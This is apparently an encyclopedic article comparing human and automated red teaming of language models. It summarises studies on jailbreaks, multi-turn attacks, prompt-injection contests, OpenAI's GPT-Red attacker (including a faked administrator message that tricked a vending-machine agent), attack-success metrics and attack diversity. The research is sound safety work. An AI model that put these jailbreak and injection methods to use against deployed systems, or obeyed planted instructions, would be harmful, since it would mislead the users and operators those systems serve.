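# Automated and human red teaming of language models

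## What do human and automated red teamers do?

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a model or system to find harmful or insecure behaviour. The practice comes from cybersecurity, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cybersecurity red teaming. Attacks on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually consist of text. A red teamer writes messages to the target model (the model under attack) and looks for replies its developer would not want, such as insults, private data or help with a crime.

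Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, cite a 2023 US executive order that defined red teaming as organised testing to find an AI system's flaws and weak points, often in a controlled setting and with the developers' help. They separate manual red teaming, in which people write the attacks, from automated red teaming, in which AI models or templates generate them. OpenAI also combines the two by having people write a first set of prompts, which a model then expands. A language model that writes attacks is called an attacker model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes, however, that the field has no consensus on the scope of red teaming, its structure or how to assess it.

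Many attacks are jailbreaks, inputs with which a user gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection diverts a model from its user's task through an instruction in material the model reads, such as an email or web page. A multi-turn attack spans several messages in one conversation. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the target's behaviour or defences.

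### Four jobs

Red teamers discover new kinds of failure, measure known ones, supply training data, and give outsiders evidence about a model. An exercise that does one of these well can be nearly useless for another.

For discovery, a single example can be enough. Ahmad and colleagues report that red teamers testing the speech mode of OpenAI's GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated the user's own voice, which was clearly a problem even without a measured rate. Finding a wide range of failures matters most. Diversity is how much the attacks in a set differ from one another, and coverage is how much of the range of possible failures they reach. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface" as the main aim of existing practice. Realism is how closely an attack resembles what real users or adversaries would do. *Lessons From Red Teaming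 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, advises testers to concentrate on harms likely to occur in the real world.

Red teamers usually measure results by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attack succeeds. A judge, which can be a person, a classifier or a model, decides whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how easily this rate can be misleading. If a harmful request has a 1% chance of getting through on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. They found a published comparison that credited one jailbreak method with success on 89% of requests and its rival with 31%. These figures measured different things, because the first used the best of 392 responses to each request and the second used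 a single response.

The attacks can also become training data. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook AI Research asked crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) to chat naturally with a bot while trying to goad it into unsafe replies. They collected 5,784 conversations and used them to train a filter. Human raters then judged replies to a set of test conversations. They found 55.0% of replies acceptable from the chatbot alone, 87.2% with an ordinary safety filter, and 94.4% with the filter trained on the attack data. The test somewhat favoured the new filter, because its training examples and the test conversations came from the same collection.

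Ahmad and colleagues argue that independent experts strengthen trust in a risk assessment because they reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest". A developer that runs its own attacker model on its own product does not get this benefit, however many failures that model finds.

### Crowdworkers against Anthropic's models

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented early example of human red teaming. The AI company Anthropic had 324 US crowdworkers make 38,961 attacks on its models between November 2021 and June 2022, and published the data.

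In each attack, a crowdworker wrote a short description of their plan, then talked with an AI assistant, usually for one to four turns, and tried to make it behave badly. The instructions offered some example topics but otherwise let people choose their own approach. At every turn the assistant produced two replies and the crowdworker picked the more harmful one. This gave them two chances per turn to catch a bad reply and produced a labelled pair for training. At the end, the crowdworkers rated their own success from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). By these ratings, they succeeded about 35% of the time.

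The assistant came in three sizes and four versions, and the crowdworkers did not know which one they had. The first version was a plain language model. The second was given a prompt of example conversations meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless. The third drafted 16 replies and showed only the two that a scoring model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to produce replies that score well on a model of human preferences. Based on the scoring model's ratings, larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while the other versions showed no clear trend with size. The third version was the hardest to attack, though Ganguli and colleagues thought it often stayed harmless by being evasive.

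The exercise measured the effect of safety methods, and its labelled pairs trained the scoring model that two of those methods relied on. It was weaker as a way of finding failures than the total of 38,961 attacks suggests. About 50 people produced about 80% of the attacks. Some used templates, asking for one insult after another and changing only the target group and the first letter. Most of the crowdworkers earned a fixed sum per set of five conversations, which rewarded working quickly.

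They also disagreed about what success was. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations and rated them on the same scale. To compare the ratings, the researchers used Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means that raters always agree, and 0 that they agree no more often than chance. Across the original attacker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32. When the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no, counting a 3 or 4 as success, it rose to 0.49. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.49 means that raters agree in about three cases out of four. Leaving out the attackers' own ratings raised the yes-or-no figure only to 0.55. Any success rate based on such judgements, including the 35%, therefore depends a good deal on who does the rating.

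Some types of attack never appeared in the data. No crowdworker asked for a malicious program, although the models were trained partly on Python code. Ganguli and colleagues suspected that domain experts would have thought of such attacks. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found that the RLHF model became offensive when asked to play a malevolent character, but the published dataset lacks this attack too. Ganguli and colleagues were also unsure whether crowdworkers could tell a dangerous answer about explosives or drug synthesis from one that was merely wrong.

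### A language model as the attacker

A few months earlier, researchers at DeepMind had automated the writing of attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), an attacker model writes a test question, the target model answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer is harmful. Later automated methods have kept some form of this loop.

Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size). The attacker was also Gopher, given a different prompt. For the judge, they trained a smaller Gopher model to recognise offensive replies, using the conversations that Xu and colleagues had collected and people had labelled. It matched the human labels 84.5% of the time. The method therefore still relied on human work, but in labelling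 the judge's training data.

The researchers tried four ways of producing questions. The zero-shot questions came first, and the other three methods all drew on them:

- **Zero-shot generation.** The attacker received only the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and continued the list. Random sampling gave 500,000 different questions.
- **Few-shot generation.** The prompt now also held five of those earlier questions as examples. The draw strongly favoured questions that had worked: one that the judge was certain had drawn an offensive reply was about 22,000 times as likely to be picked as one it was certain had not.
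- **Supervised learning.** The researchers trained the attacker further on the zero-shot questions that had succeeded, so that it would write more like them. They went through the data only once, to preserve variety.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Starting from the supervised version, the attacker wrote questions and received a reward that rose with the judge's confidence that the reply was offensive. Training then made high-reward questions more likely.

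An attacker trained by reinforcement learning may learn to repeat a single question if that question reliably earns a high reward. Perez and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grew as the attacker's word-by-word predictions moved away from those it started with, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Training minimised a weighted sum, α × (KL penalty) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss), so a lower α favoured reward over variety. They tried α values of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3.

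They used Self-BLEU to measure how varied the questions were. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. Self-BLEU compares each question with others from the same method and takes the closest match, so high scores mean repetitive questions. It compares only wording, so two differently phrased questions that expose the same flaw count as diverse.

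| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Questions themselves offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 2.3% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 7.1% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 19.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 18.9% |
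| Few-shot, 7-billion-parameter attacker | 13.4% | 33.7 | 36.1% |
| Human-written | 11.7% | 48.5 | 35.6% |

Even at a failure rate of 3.7%, the zero-shot method found 18,444 apparent failures across 500,000 questions, with almost no human effort. The strongest reinforcement-learning run raised the rate to 42.3%, largely by repeatedly asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it; 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". That run helps show how badly a determined adversary could embarrass this chatbot, but it was little more useful for discovering failures than one good question.

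The reported failure rate depends on the judge's accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if a is the attacks' true success rate, a judge will on average report (true-positive rate × a) + (false-positive rate × (1 − a)). When real failures are rare, the second term can be much larger than the first. A judge that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless replies would report a 3.7% failure rate for a chatbot that never offended anyone. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the judge's score also determined the attacker's reward, so the attacker was rewarded as much for a harmless reply that the judge misread as for an offensive one. Perez and colleagues noted that such classifiers are often inaccurate or biased, and advised that where false positives are common, flagged replies should be treated only as candidates for other classifiers or people to check. Many of the flagged replies were real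 failures. For instance, the chatbot insulted its users and repeated a joke about dyslexic people that appeared 546 times in its training text.

The researchers could also make the loop look for other problems by writing a new prompt, which usually took a few minutes. In one test, the prompt asked for questions about phone numbers, and a simple text-pattern matcher judged the replies. The 100,000 questions produced 3,206 replies containing a phone number, and some of the numbers belonged to real people. The researchers also let attacker and target hold whole conversations, and found that the share of offensive replies tended to rise as an adversarial conversation went on, a trend that single questions would have missed.

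### The first comparison with human questions

As a human benchmark, Perez and colleagues asked the Gopher chatbot 2,598 opening questions from conversations collected by Xu and colleagues. The questions drew offensive replies 11.7% of the time and had a Self-BLEU, a measure of repetitiveness, of 48.5. Questions generated by reinforcement learning at α = 0.4 were slightly more successful and slightly more repetitive. Those from a few-shot attacker with only 7 billion parameters drew offensive replies more often than the human questions and were less repetitive.

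This comparison is weaker evidence against human red teamers than it looks. The crowdworkers had written their questions two years earlier to provoke other chatbots, mostly variants of Facebook's BlenderBot, and never saw a reply from Gopher, whereas three of the four automated methods learned from Gopher's replies. The human questions were also only the first lines of conversations planned to run for 14 turns, so the comparison left out anything the crowdworkers did after a bot replied.

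The comparison suggests that human and automated red teamers find different failures. More than a third of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most a fifth of those from the 280-billion-parameter attacker. The attacker more often got a bad reply to an innocent-sounding question. Of the 100 phrases most closely tied to offensive replies from the Gopher chatbot, 37 did not appear in the human-led conversations. Some of that gap must exist because the humans talked to a different chatbot, since a phrase can be peculiar to one model.

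Perez and colleagues presented their automated method as a way of "complementing manual testing" and warned that it would not find every critical oversight. Ganguli and colleagues didn't claim that automation could replace people either, but they called fully manual red teaming expensive and possibly slow. Their crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000. They planned to compare the efficacy and diversity of manual and automated attacks in future work. Both papers predate the release of ChatGPT, and most tests of people and attacker models against the same target were done by later researchers working with much stronger models.

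## Which breaks models more often, people or automated attackers?

In 2024, skilled people broke defended language models much more often than automated attacks did. By July 2026, OpenAI had an attacker model that succeeded in about six times as many test scenarios as people did. Automated attackers have probably overtaken people for some kinds of attack, but no comparison has given both sides the same time, access and number of attackers. Most of the companies that ran the comparisons had a commercial interest in the result.

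### Scale AI's jailbreak experiments

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, August 2024) compared experienced human red teamers with six automated attacks. The paper came from researchers at Scale AI, which sells human red teaming to AI developers. Both groups of attackers tried to get copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to answer the same 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Each copy had a different published defence.

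One person had 30 minutes to break the model on a given request. If that person only partly succeeded, a second started over, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. For the automated side, the researchers counted the model as broken on a request if any of the six methods worked. The table shows the share of requests on which each side succeeded.

| Defence | People | Six automated attacks, pooled | Best single automated attack |
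|---|---|---|---|
| RR (disrupts harmful internal states) | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT (trains against attacks on internal states) | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA (trains the model to refuse even mid-answer) | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |

People's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the pooled automated attacks. People also broke a fourth defence, the proprietary CYGNET, on 70.4% of requests. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, though their set-up may have been different.

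However, all six automated attacks had to succeed with a single message, while people could hold a conversation. About 92% of the people's successful jailbreaks took more than one turn. One of their tactics was to ask a series of harmless-looking questions that add up to a harmful one, which is impossible in a single message. The researchers left out Crescendo, an existing automated multi-turn attack, because its code was not public. Some of the automated attacks did have the advantage of access to the target's internal workings. Li and colleagues warned against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that people are better, and noted that human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more. Their experiment does show that a person can break a defence within half an hour even if it stops nearly all of the usual automated attacks.

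In Scale AI's next study, *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) had language models carry out the multi-turn attacks. Safety-trained models normally refuse to write jailbreaks, so an experienced red teamer wrote a conversation that gets a model to help. The same conversation worked on nearly every model the researchers tried. The attacker model then planned an attack, talked to the target for several turns, received a judge's verdict and tried again with a record of its earlier failures. It could repeat this cycle up to ten times per strategy, starting with its own ideas and, if those failed, working through eight strategies that human red teamers had written.

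With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the attacker, this method broke OpenAI's GPT-4o on 97.5% of 200 HarmBench requests, which matched Scale AI's human red teamers. In the first version of the work, Scale AI had reported 93% for its best attacker model and 98% for people. But GPT-4o was so easy to break that both sides scored close to the maximum, and the test can't show which is stronger. Against Claude Sonnet 3.5, a harder target, the best attacker model, OpenAI's o3, reached 60.5% and did worse than the best of the other methods compared. The human-written strategies also helped more against this target. So by 2025 attacker models could carry out a multi-turn jailbreak about as well as an expert, at least against a weak target, but they still used some of the experts' ideas.

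### Crucible's volunteers

Dreadnode, which develops AI red-teaming software, runs Crucible, an online collection of security puzzles. In many of them, the player must get a language model to reveal a secret. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Dreadnode researchers Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles. Users who automated their attacks on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

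A person was behind every one of these attacks, so the result is not simply a win for machines over people. Crucible gives its users sample Python code for sending queries, and "automated" often meant that someone ran a script to try many variations of an idea. In one session, a user looking for a hidden database table got it on the 614th attempt. Of the 347 cases that counted as automated, 187 (54%) were hybrids, in which the same user also attacked the same puzzle by hand. Hybrids succeeded 63.1% of the time, and fully automated cases did 76.9% of the time.

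Users also chose whether to automate, and those who write a script are probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor. The sessions Mulla and colleagues classed as automated averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual sessions. Their sorting rules added to this difference, because they began by labelling sessions of 10 or fewer requests as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated. A visitor who lost interest after three messages would therefore normally count as a failure of the manual method. Automation still had the higher solve rate on most individual puzzles, so the overall gap in solve rates isn't just due to which puzzles people chose to automate. For some puzzles, though, the data contain only one or two automated solutions. The study is good evidence that persistence helps and that a script makes it easy to persist, but it provides little evidence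 on whether an attacker model can outdo a person.

### One search against hundreds of people

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) contains the result most favourable to human attackers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the attack success rates originally published for most of them were near zero.

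For prompt injections, they could compare people with an automated attacker. Two of the researchers from HackAPrompt, which is known for prompt-hacking competitions, organised an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, and more than 500 people entered. In a simulated workplace, contestants attacked AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email and calendars. They wrote text to plant in the material an agent would read, watched what the agent did and revised their attempts.

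The automated attacker used an evolutionary search. A language model wrote candidate injections, a second model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the program kept the most promising candidates and asked for variations on them, using up to 800 queries to the target. People and the search both attacked 29 of the same scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

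Pooling accounts for a lot of this difference, since extra people raise a score just as extra tries do. If n independent attackers each have a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 300 attackers each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A crowd of people who nearly always fail can therefore score close to 100%. Real contestants differ in skill and copy each other's tricks, so the formula is only a guide, but the contest had similar cases. Only 0.4% of submissions succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini on a low reasoning setting with a defence called Spotlighting, but people still beat that challenge and every other one.

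The search, by contrast, had one run per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues found that its results varied a lot between runs. Suppose each additional run had a 10% chance of breaking each scenario the first run missed. Ten more runs would then break about 65% of those scenarios on average, raising the search's success rate from 69% to about 89%.

Comparing the search with individuals avoids the pooling problem, but only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. The pooled figure is still more relevant for a company about to release a product to millions of people, since a single success may be enough to do damage.

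The same study warns that attackers can learn to exploit automated judges. In one experiment, an attacker that had to make a model output a particular phrase learned to repeat the phrase many times. This raised its score because the model tended to echo the phrase, but it revealed nothing useful about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their attacks by hand. In the contest, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the planted instruction, and human judges settled appeals when that check went wrong.

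### GPT-Red

Nine months later, OpenAI reported a very different result. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues including Nasr, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained mainly to write prompt injections. The earlier search had used an off-the-shelf model to suggest attacks. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, and its extra training used about as much computing power as the final training stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

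OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defenders learn by competing with each other. Each round went roughly as follows:

1. The program picked a task, such as searching the web or editing code, along with a defender model and a harmful goal, such as leaking a password.
2. GPT-Red could change one part of what the defender would read, for example a single search result. It tried out attacks on the defender, studied the responses and submitted a final version.
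3. Automatic checks rejected attacks that broke the rules, for instance by altering something a real attacker could not reach.
4. The defender ran with the attack in place. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack worked, and the defender earned one for resisting it and finishing its original task.
5. Both models then updated on their rewards.

As the defenders learned to resist old attacks, GPT-Red had to find new ones. In Perez and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the target never changed, so the attacker could keep repeating a question that worked.

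To compare its automated attacker, GPT-Red, with people, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of a public contest and used GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. OpenAI made the attacker, the target and the copy of the contest, and it uses the result to promote the safety of its newer models.

The human attacks came from a contest led by the security company Gray Swan AI and described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts, or about 3%, succeeded. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

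OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how it calculated the human score of 13% of scenarios from these attempts. If it had pooled people's attempts as Nasr and colleagues did, the score would probably have been far higher. Spread evenly, the contest's attempts come to about 510 for each model in each scenario. Even at 0.5% per attempt, the lowest success rate for any model, the pooling formula gives a 92% chance of at least one success. Some scenarios are much harder than others, which would lower the true figure, but it is unlikely to fall to 13%. Wallace and colleagues call their measure an average success rate, and report that GPT-5.5 roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack without testing it. The 13% therefore looks more like the success rate of a typical human attack than that of the whole group or its best members. GPT-Red, by contrast, scored 84% after testing its attacks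 on the target and revising them.

GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 when both could query the target the same number of times, so extra attempts don't fully explain its strength. In a separate test, GPT-Red attacked a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent from the company Andon Labs. It practised on a simulation, then used a message faked to look as if it came from a trusted administrator. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. The test shows that GPT-Red's attacks work outside the laboratory, but not that people would have failed, because nobody set human attackers the same task.

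OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the rebuilt contest, GPT-Red's success rate fell below 4% of attempts. Only 0.05% of its direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes as the user and tries to override the developer's instructions, worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large gain in security against GPT-Red, but weaker evidence about other attackers, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's output. When the researchers held back GPT-Red's strongest attacks and whole types of task from the training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. It also resisted all the human attacks from the contest dataset, but people had written those for older models. Nasr and colleagues found failures largely in defences that had stopped old attacks but then failed against new ones.

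Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red is not universally better than people, who may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it missed. They do not name an attack on which people still win, but they say GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks. Scale AI's red teamers had done so well with multi-turn jailbreaks in particular.

The 2025 and 2026 results can both be right. Nasr and colleagues compared one run of a fairly simple search with the combined efforts of a crowd, while OpenAI compared a heavily trained attacker with what seems to be an average over human attacks. GPT-Red is probably far better than a typical contestant at writing prompt injections for a set scenario. We don't yet know whether it beats the best contestants, or a few hundred of them together.

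### Will people fall further behind?

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) forecasts that human red teamers will become less effective as models outgrow them. The study had language models attack one another in more than 600 attacker–target pairs and related the success rate to the gap in general capability between the two. The researchers fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve of the form

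success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × gap))

where the gap is the attacker's capability minus the target's, and a and b are numbers fitted to the data. Success is close to certain when the attacker is far more capable, close to zero when it is far less capable, and changes fastest in between. Human ability stays roughly fixed while models improve, so on this curve people slide towards zero.

The forecast is weak where it places people on the curve, because its data come from models attacking models and a human enters only as a single benchmark score. A general test score may predict how well a language model attacks, since models that do well on one task tend to do well on others, but it's a poor guide to a person's skill at attacking, because someone might do badly in an exam and still be an excellent liar. People can also learn from each other and use attacker models as tools, as Crucible's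 hybrid users did with their scripts. Even if the forecast is right about individuals, a crowd's chance of at least one success would fall more slowly. If each person's chance fell from 1% to 0.1%, a contest would need 3,000 independent attackers instead of 300 to keep the crowd's chance at 95%.

### When are two success rates comparable?

Chouldechova and colleagues, who pointed out the misleading comparison between 392 tries and one, argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if both validly measure the same thing. The rates measure different things when results are pooled over more tries for one side than the other, or when the rules differ, such as allowing one side a conversation and the other a single message.

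The second condition can fail even when both sides have the same judge. Scale AI's first study used GPT-4o as a judge and checked it against human reviewers. In a sample of automated attacks, GPT-4o caught every real success but also accepted many failures, such as answers that covered only part of a request. With human attacks, it rejected between 6% and 12% of the jailbreaks that reviewers had approved, depending on the defence. Relying on GPT-4o alone would therefore have overstated the success of automated attacks and understated that of human ones. The researchers had people review every automated attack that GPT-4o marked as successful, but accepted the undercount of human successes to keep those figures conservative.

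Equal budgets are harder to arrange, because there is no natural way to equate an hour of a person's work with a thousand automated queries. Nasr and colleagues point out that an automated attack may need many more attempts than a person and still finish sooner. The fair budget depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester who wants to know whether someone will eventually break a public product can reasonably let both sides pool as many attempts as real attackers could make. A developer deciding whether to hire more red teamers or buy more computing time should instead give each the same amount of money and count the different failures they find, because a success rate alone doesn't show how many different failures there were.

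## Do automated attacks find as wide and realistic a range of failures?

Attacker models can find thousands of failures, but those rewarded only for success tend to settle on a few tactics. Researchers can reduce this repetition by also rewarding attacks that differ from earlier ones. This makes the attacks more varied in wording and style, but there is less evidence that it exposes more kinds of harm. Human red teamers have blind spots too, and their attacks are quite unlike the conversations that real users complain about.

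### Why a high success rate can hide repetition

An attacker that repeats one successful trick can have a 100% success rate and still reveal only one flaw. Perez and colleagues' 2022 attacker showed some of this repetition in its questions about being invisible. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem with a newer target, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. An attacker rewarded mainly for setting off a moderation classifier did so 96% of the time, but its attacks were almost identical.

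Two attacks can also differ in one respect and match in another. Beutel and colleagues describe two requests for a satirical newspaper column, one about running over protesters and the other about robbing trans people. The harms differ but the tactic is the same, so a model that learned to recognize fake satire might resist both. Attacks can likewise use the same tactic, such as asking for a short story, without sharing a sentence. Testers therefore need separate measures for wording, tactic and type of harm.

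Self-BLEU compares only wording. To compare meaning, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Identical texts score 1, and subtracting the score from 1 gives a distance. The distance reflects both topic and tactic, so it doesn't show which has changed. Coverage is harder to measure, because it requires a list of all the ways a model could fail. Testers have to use lists of known harms instead, which leave out any failure nobody has thought of.

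### Rewarding attacks for being different

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, gave an attacker model extra reward for novelty. The reward was larger when an attack was less similar, in wording and embedding, to those the model had already written during training. Making the attacker's word choices more random helped less, probably because the added randomness doesn't depend on what the attacker has already tried.

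Hong and colleagues' attacker model had only 137 million parameters, yet it found 196 prompts that led Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model to give replies a classifier rated as toxic. In a small pilot, 16 of the researchers and their colleagues tried to do the same for five minutes each. None of their 100 prompts worked, which the researchers took as a sign of the strength of automated red teaming.

But the attacker model had far more tries. In similar experiments it wrote 40,000 prompts. If it did so here, its 196 successes are a rate of about 0.5%, and a random 100 of its prompts would have had a 61% chance of containing no success either. Some of the 196 also look like classifier errors. For example, Llama told one user that they couldn't become a doctor because they were a language model. The classifier gave this reply a 94% probability of being toxic, but the reply is confused, not toxic.

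Later in 2024, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI split the problem in two, by first collecting varied goals and then training an attacker to achieve them in varied ways:

1. A language model wrote a long list of goals, such as getting the target to urge daily exercise when the user had asked about something else. For jailbreaks, the researchers took 5,000 goals from messages that people had written to provoke unsafe replies.
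2. A model also wrote a success test for each goal, for example "Does this text urge daily exercise?" A judge model answered the question, and its confidence in "yes" became the success score. For jailbreaks, the researchers averaged this score with one from a moderation classifier.
3. The attacker received a goal with a simple example attack, and earned more if its first attempt stayed close to the example. Since the examples all differed, this discouraged it from using one attack for everything.
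4. The attacker then wrote further attacks on the same goal, with its earlier attempts in view. Each one earned more the less it resembled the closest earlier attempt. Before comparing them, the program removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal, so that mainly style and tactics counted.
5. Long attacks lost some of their reward. An attacker can easily seem original by adding irrelevant text, and real people are more likely to come across short attacks.

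The program multiplied the scores:

reward = success × closeness to example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

The closeness score applied only to the first attempt and the difference score only to later ones. Because the terms were multiplied, a high score on one could not make up for a very low score on another. The table shows how several attackers did at jailbreaking GPT-4 Turbo. Higher diversity scores mean more varied attacks.

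| Attacker | Set off the moderation classifier | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Met the assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Curiosity-driven | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 1% |
| Goals and examples, but no reward for difference | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 | 15% |
| Full method | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 | 3% |

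The full method made attacks much more varied in style while keeping most of the success, but the attacks met their assigned goals only 3% of the time. The researchers had averaged the two success scores, so an attacker could get half the marks for any reply that the classifier flagged, and it largely ignored its goals. As a result, the varied list of goals didn't lead to an equally varied set of harms. The method did better at prompt injection, where a goal's own test was the only measure of success. It met 35% of its goals there, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker, and kept most of that attacker's variety of style.

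### Combining known attacks

In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to make attacks more varied by continually adding new ones to a library. One AI agent searches for recent research on jailbreaks, turns promising methods into code and keeps those that pass a trial. A second agent takes the name of a risk, such as hate speech, writes test cases for it and chooses combinations of attacks based on a record of what has worked before. The researchers say the system's tests are as diverse as human-curated ones across 314 categories of risk.

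Their evidence for this is a plot of embeddings for successful test cases from three of the 43 broader groups of categories, and they give no diversity score. The system also relies heavily on human work. It started with an existing list of risks and four attacks based on human ones, and it learned others from published papers. The reported success rates are also inconsistent. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers give 82% in their tables and 86% in the text. They claim higher success than rival methods on every target, but one rival beat theirs on GPT-4o by 76% to 69%. Still, the attacks that the agent added to the library were useful. Using only those, the system succeeded against Llama 78% of the time, compared with 75% using only the four starting attacks.

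### How training narrows an attacker

Recent attackers still become repetitive when they aren't rewarded for variety. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained an attacker that succeeded on 90% to 91% of harmful requests against GPT-4.1, but its attacks came to rely on a small number of framings. Two techniques for keeping its word choices varied did little to bring back other tactics. The researchers suspect that this narrowness also weakened the models they trained to resist such attacks. One of those models' failure rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a set of jailbreaks in a different style.

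Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing step by step. In three separate runs, a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a small target trained against each other for 12 rounds, with two updates to the attacker and one to the target in each round. For every update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 harmful requests. Training then reinforced the successful ones, with no reward for variety. To track diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other requests, and calculated

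diversity retention = average distance between the trained attacker's attacks / average distance between the untrained attacker's attacks

with distances taken between attacks on the same request. A value of 1 means that no variety has been lost.

By the end, retention was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs, while the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded had risen from 4% or less to 85%, 58% and 77%. Variety did not fall steadily, and in two runs it rose at first. Attacks also got longer, which affects embedding distances. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention was higher, about 0.7.

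The tactics also changed. None of the untrained attacker's 20 successes presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical, but 63% of successes in the last three updates did. This share varied a lot between runs, and at the final update it was 79% in one run and 32% in another.

This is good evidence that such an attacker can become more successful and less varied at the same time, but it comes from only three runs, 26 requests and single-message attacks on one small model. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results and didn't have people check the tactic labels. The study had no attacker that trained against a fixed target, so it can't show whether training the two models together made the loss of variety worse. Tava supplied the harmful requests, so the study didn't test whether an attacker would come up with new kinds of harm.

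### Are the attacks new and realistic?

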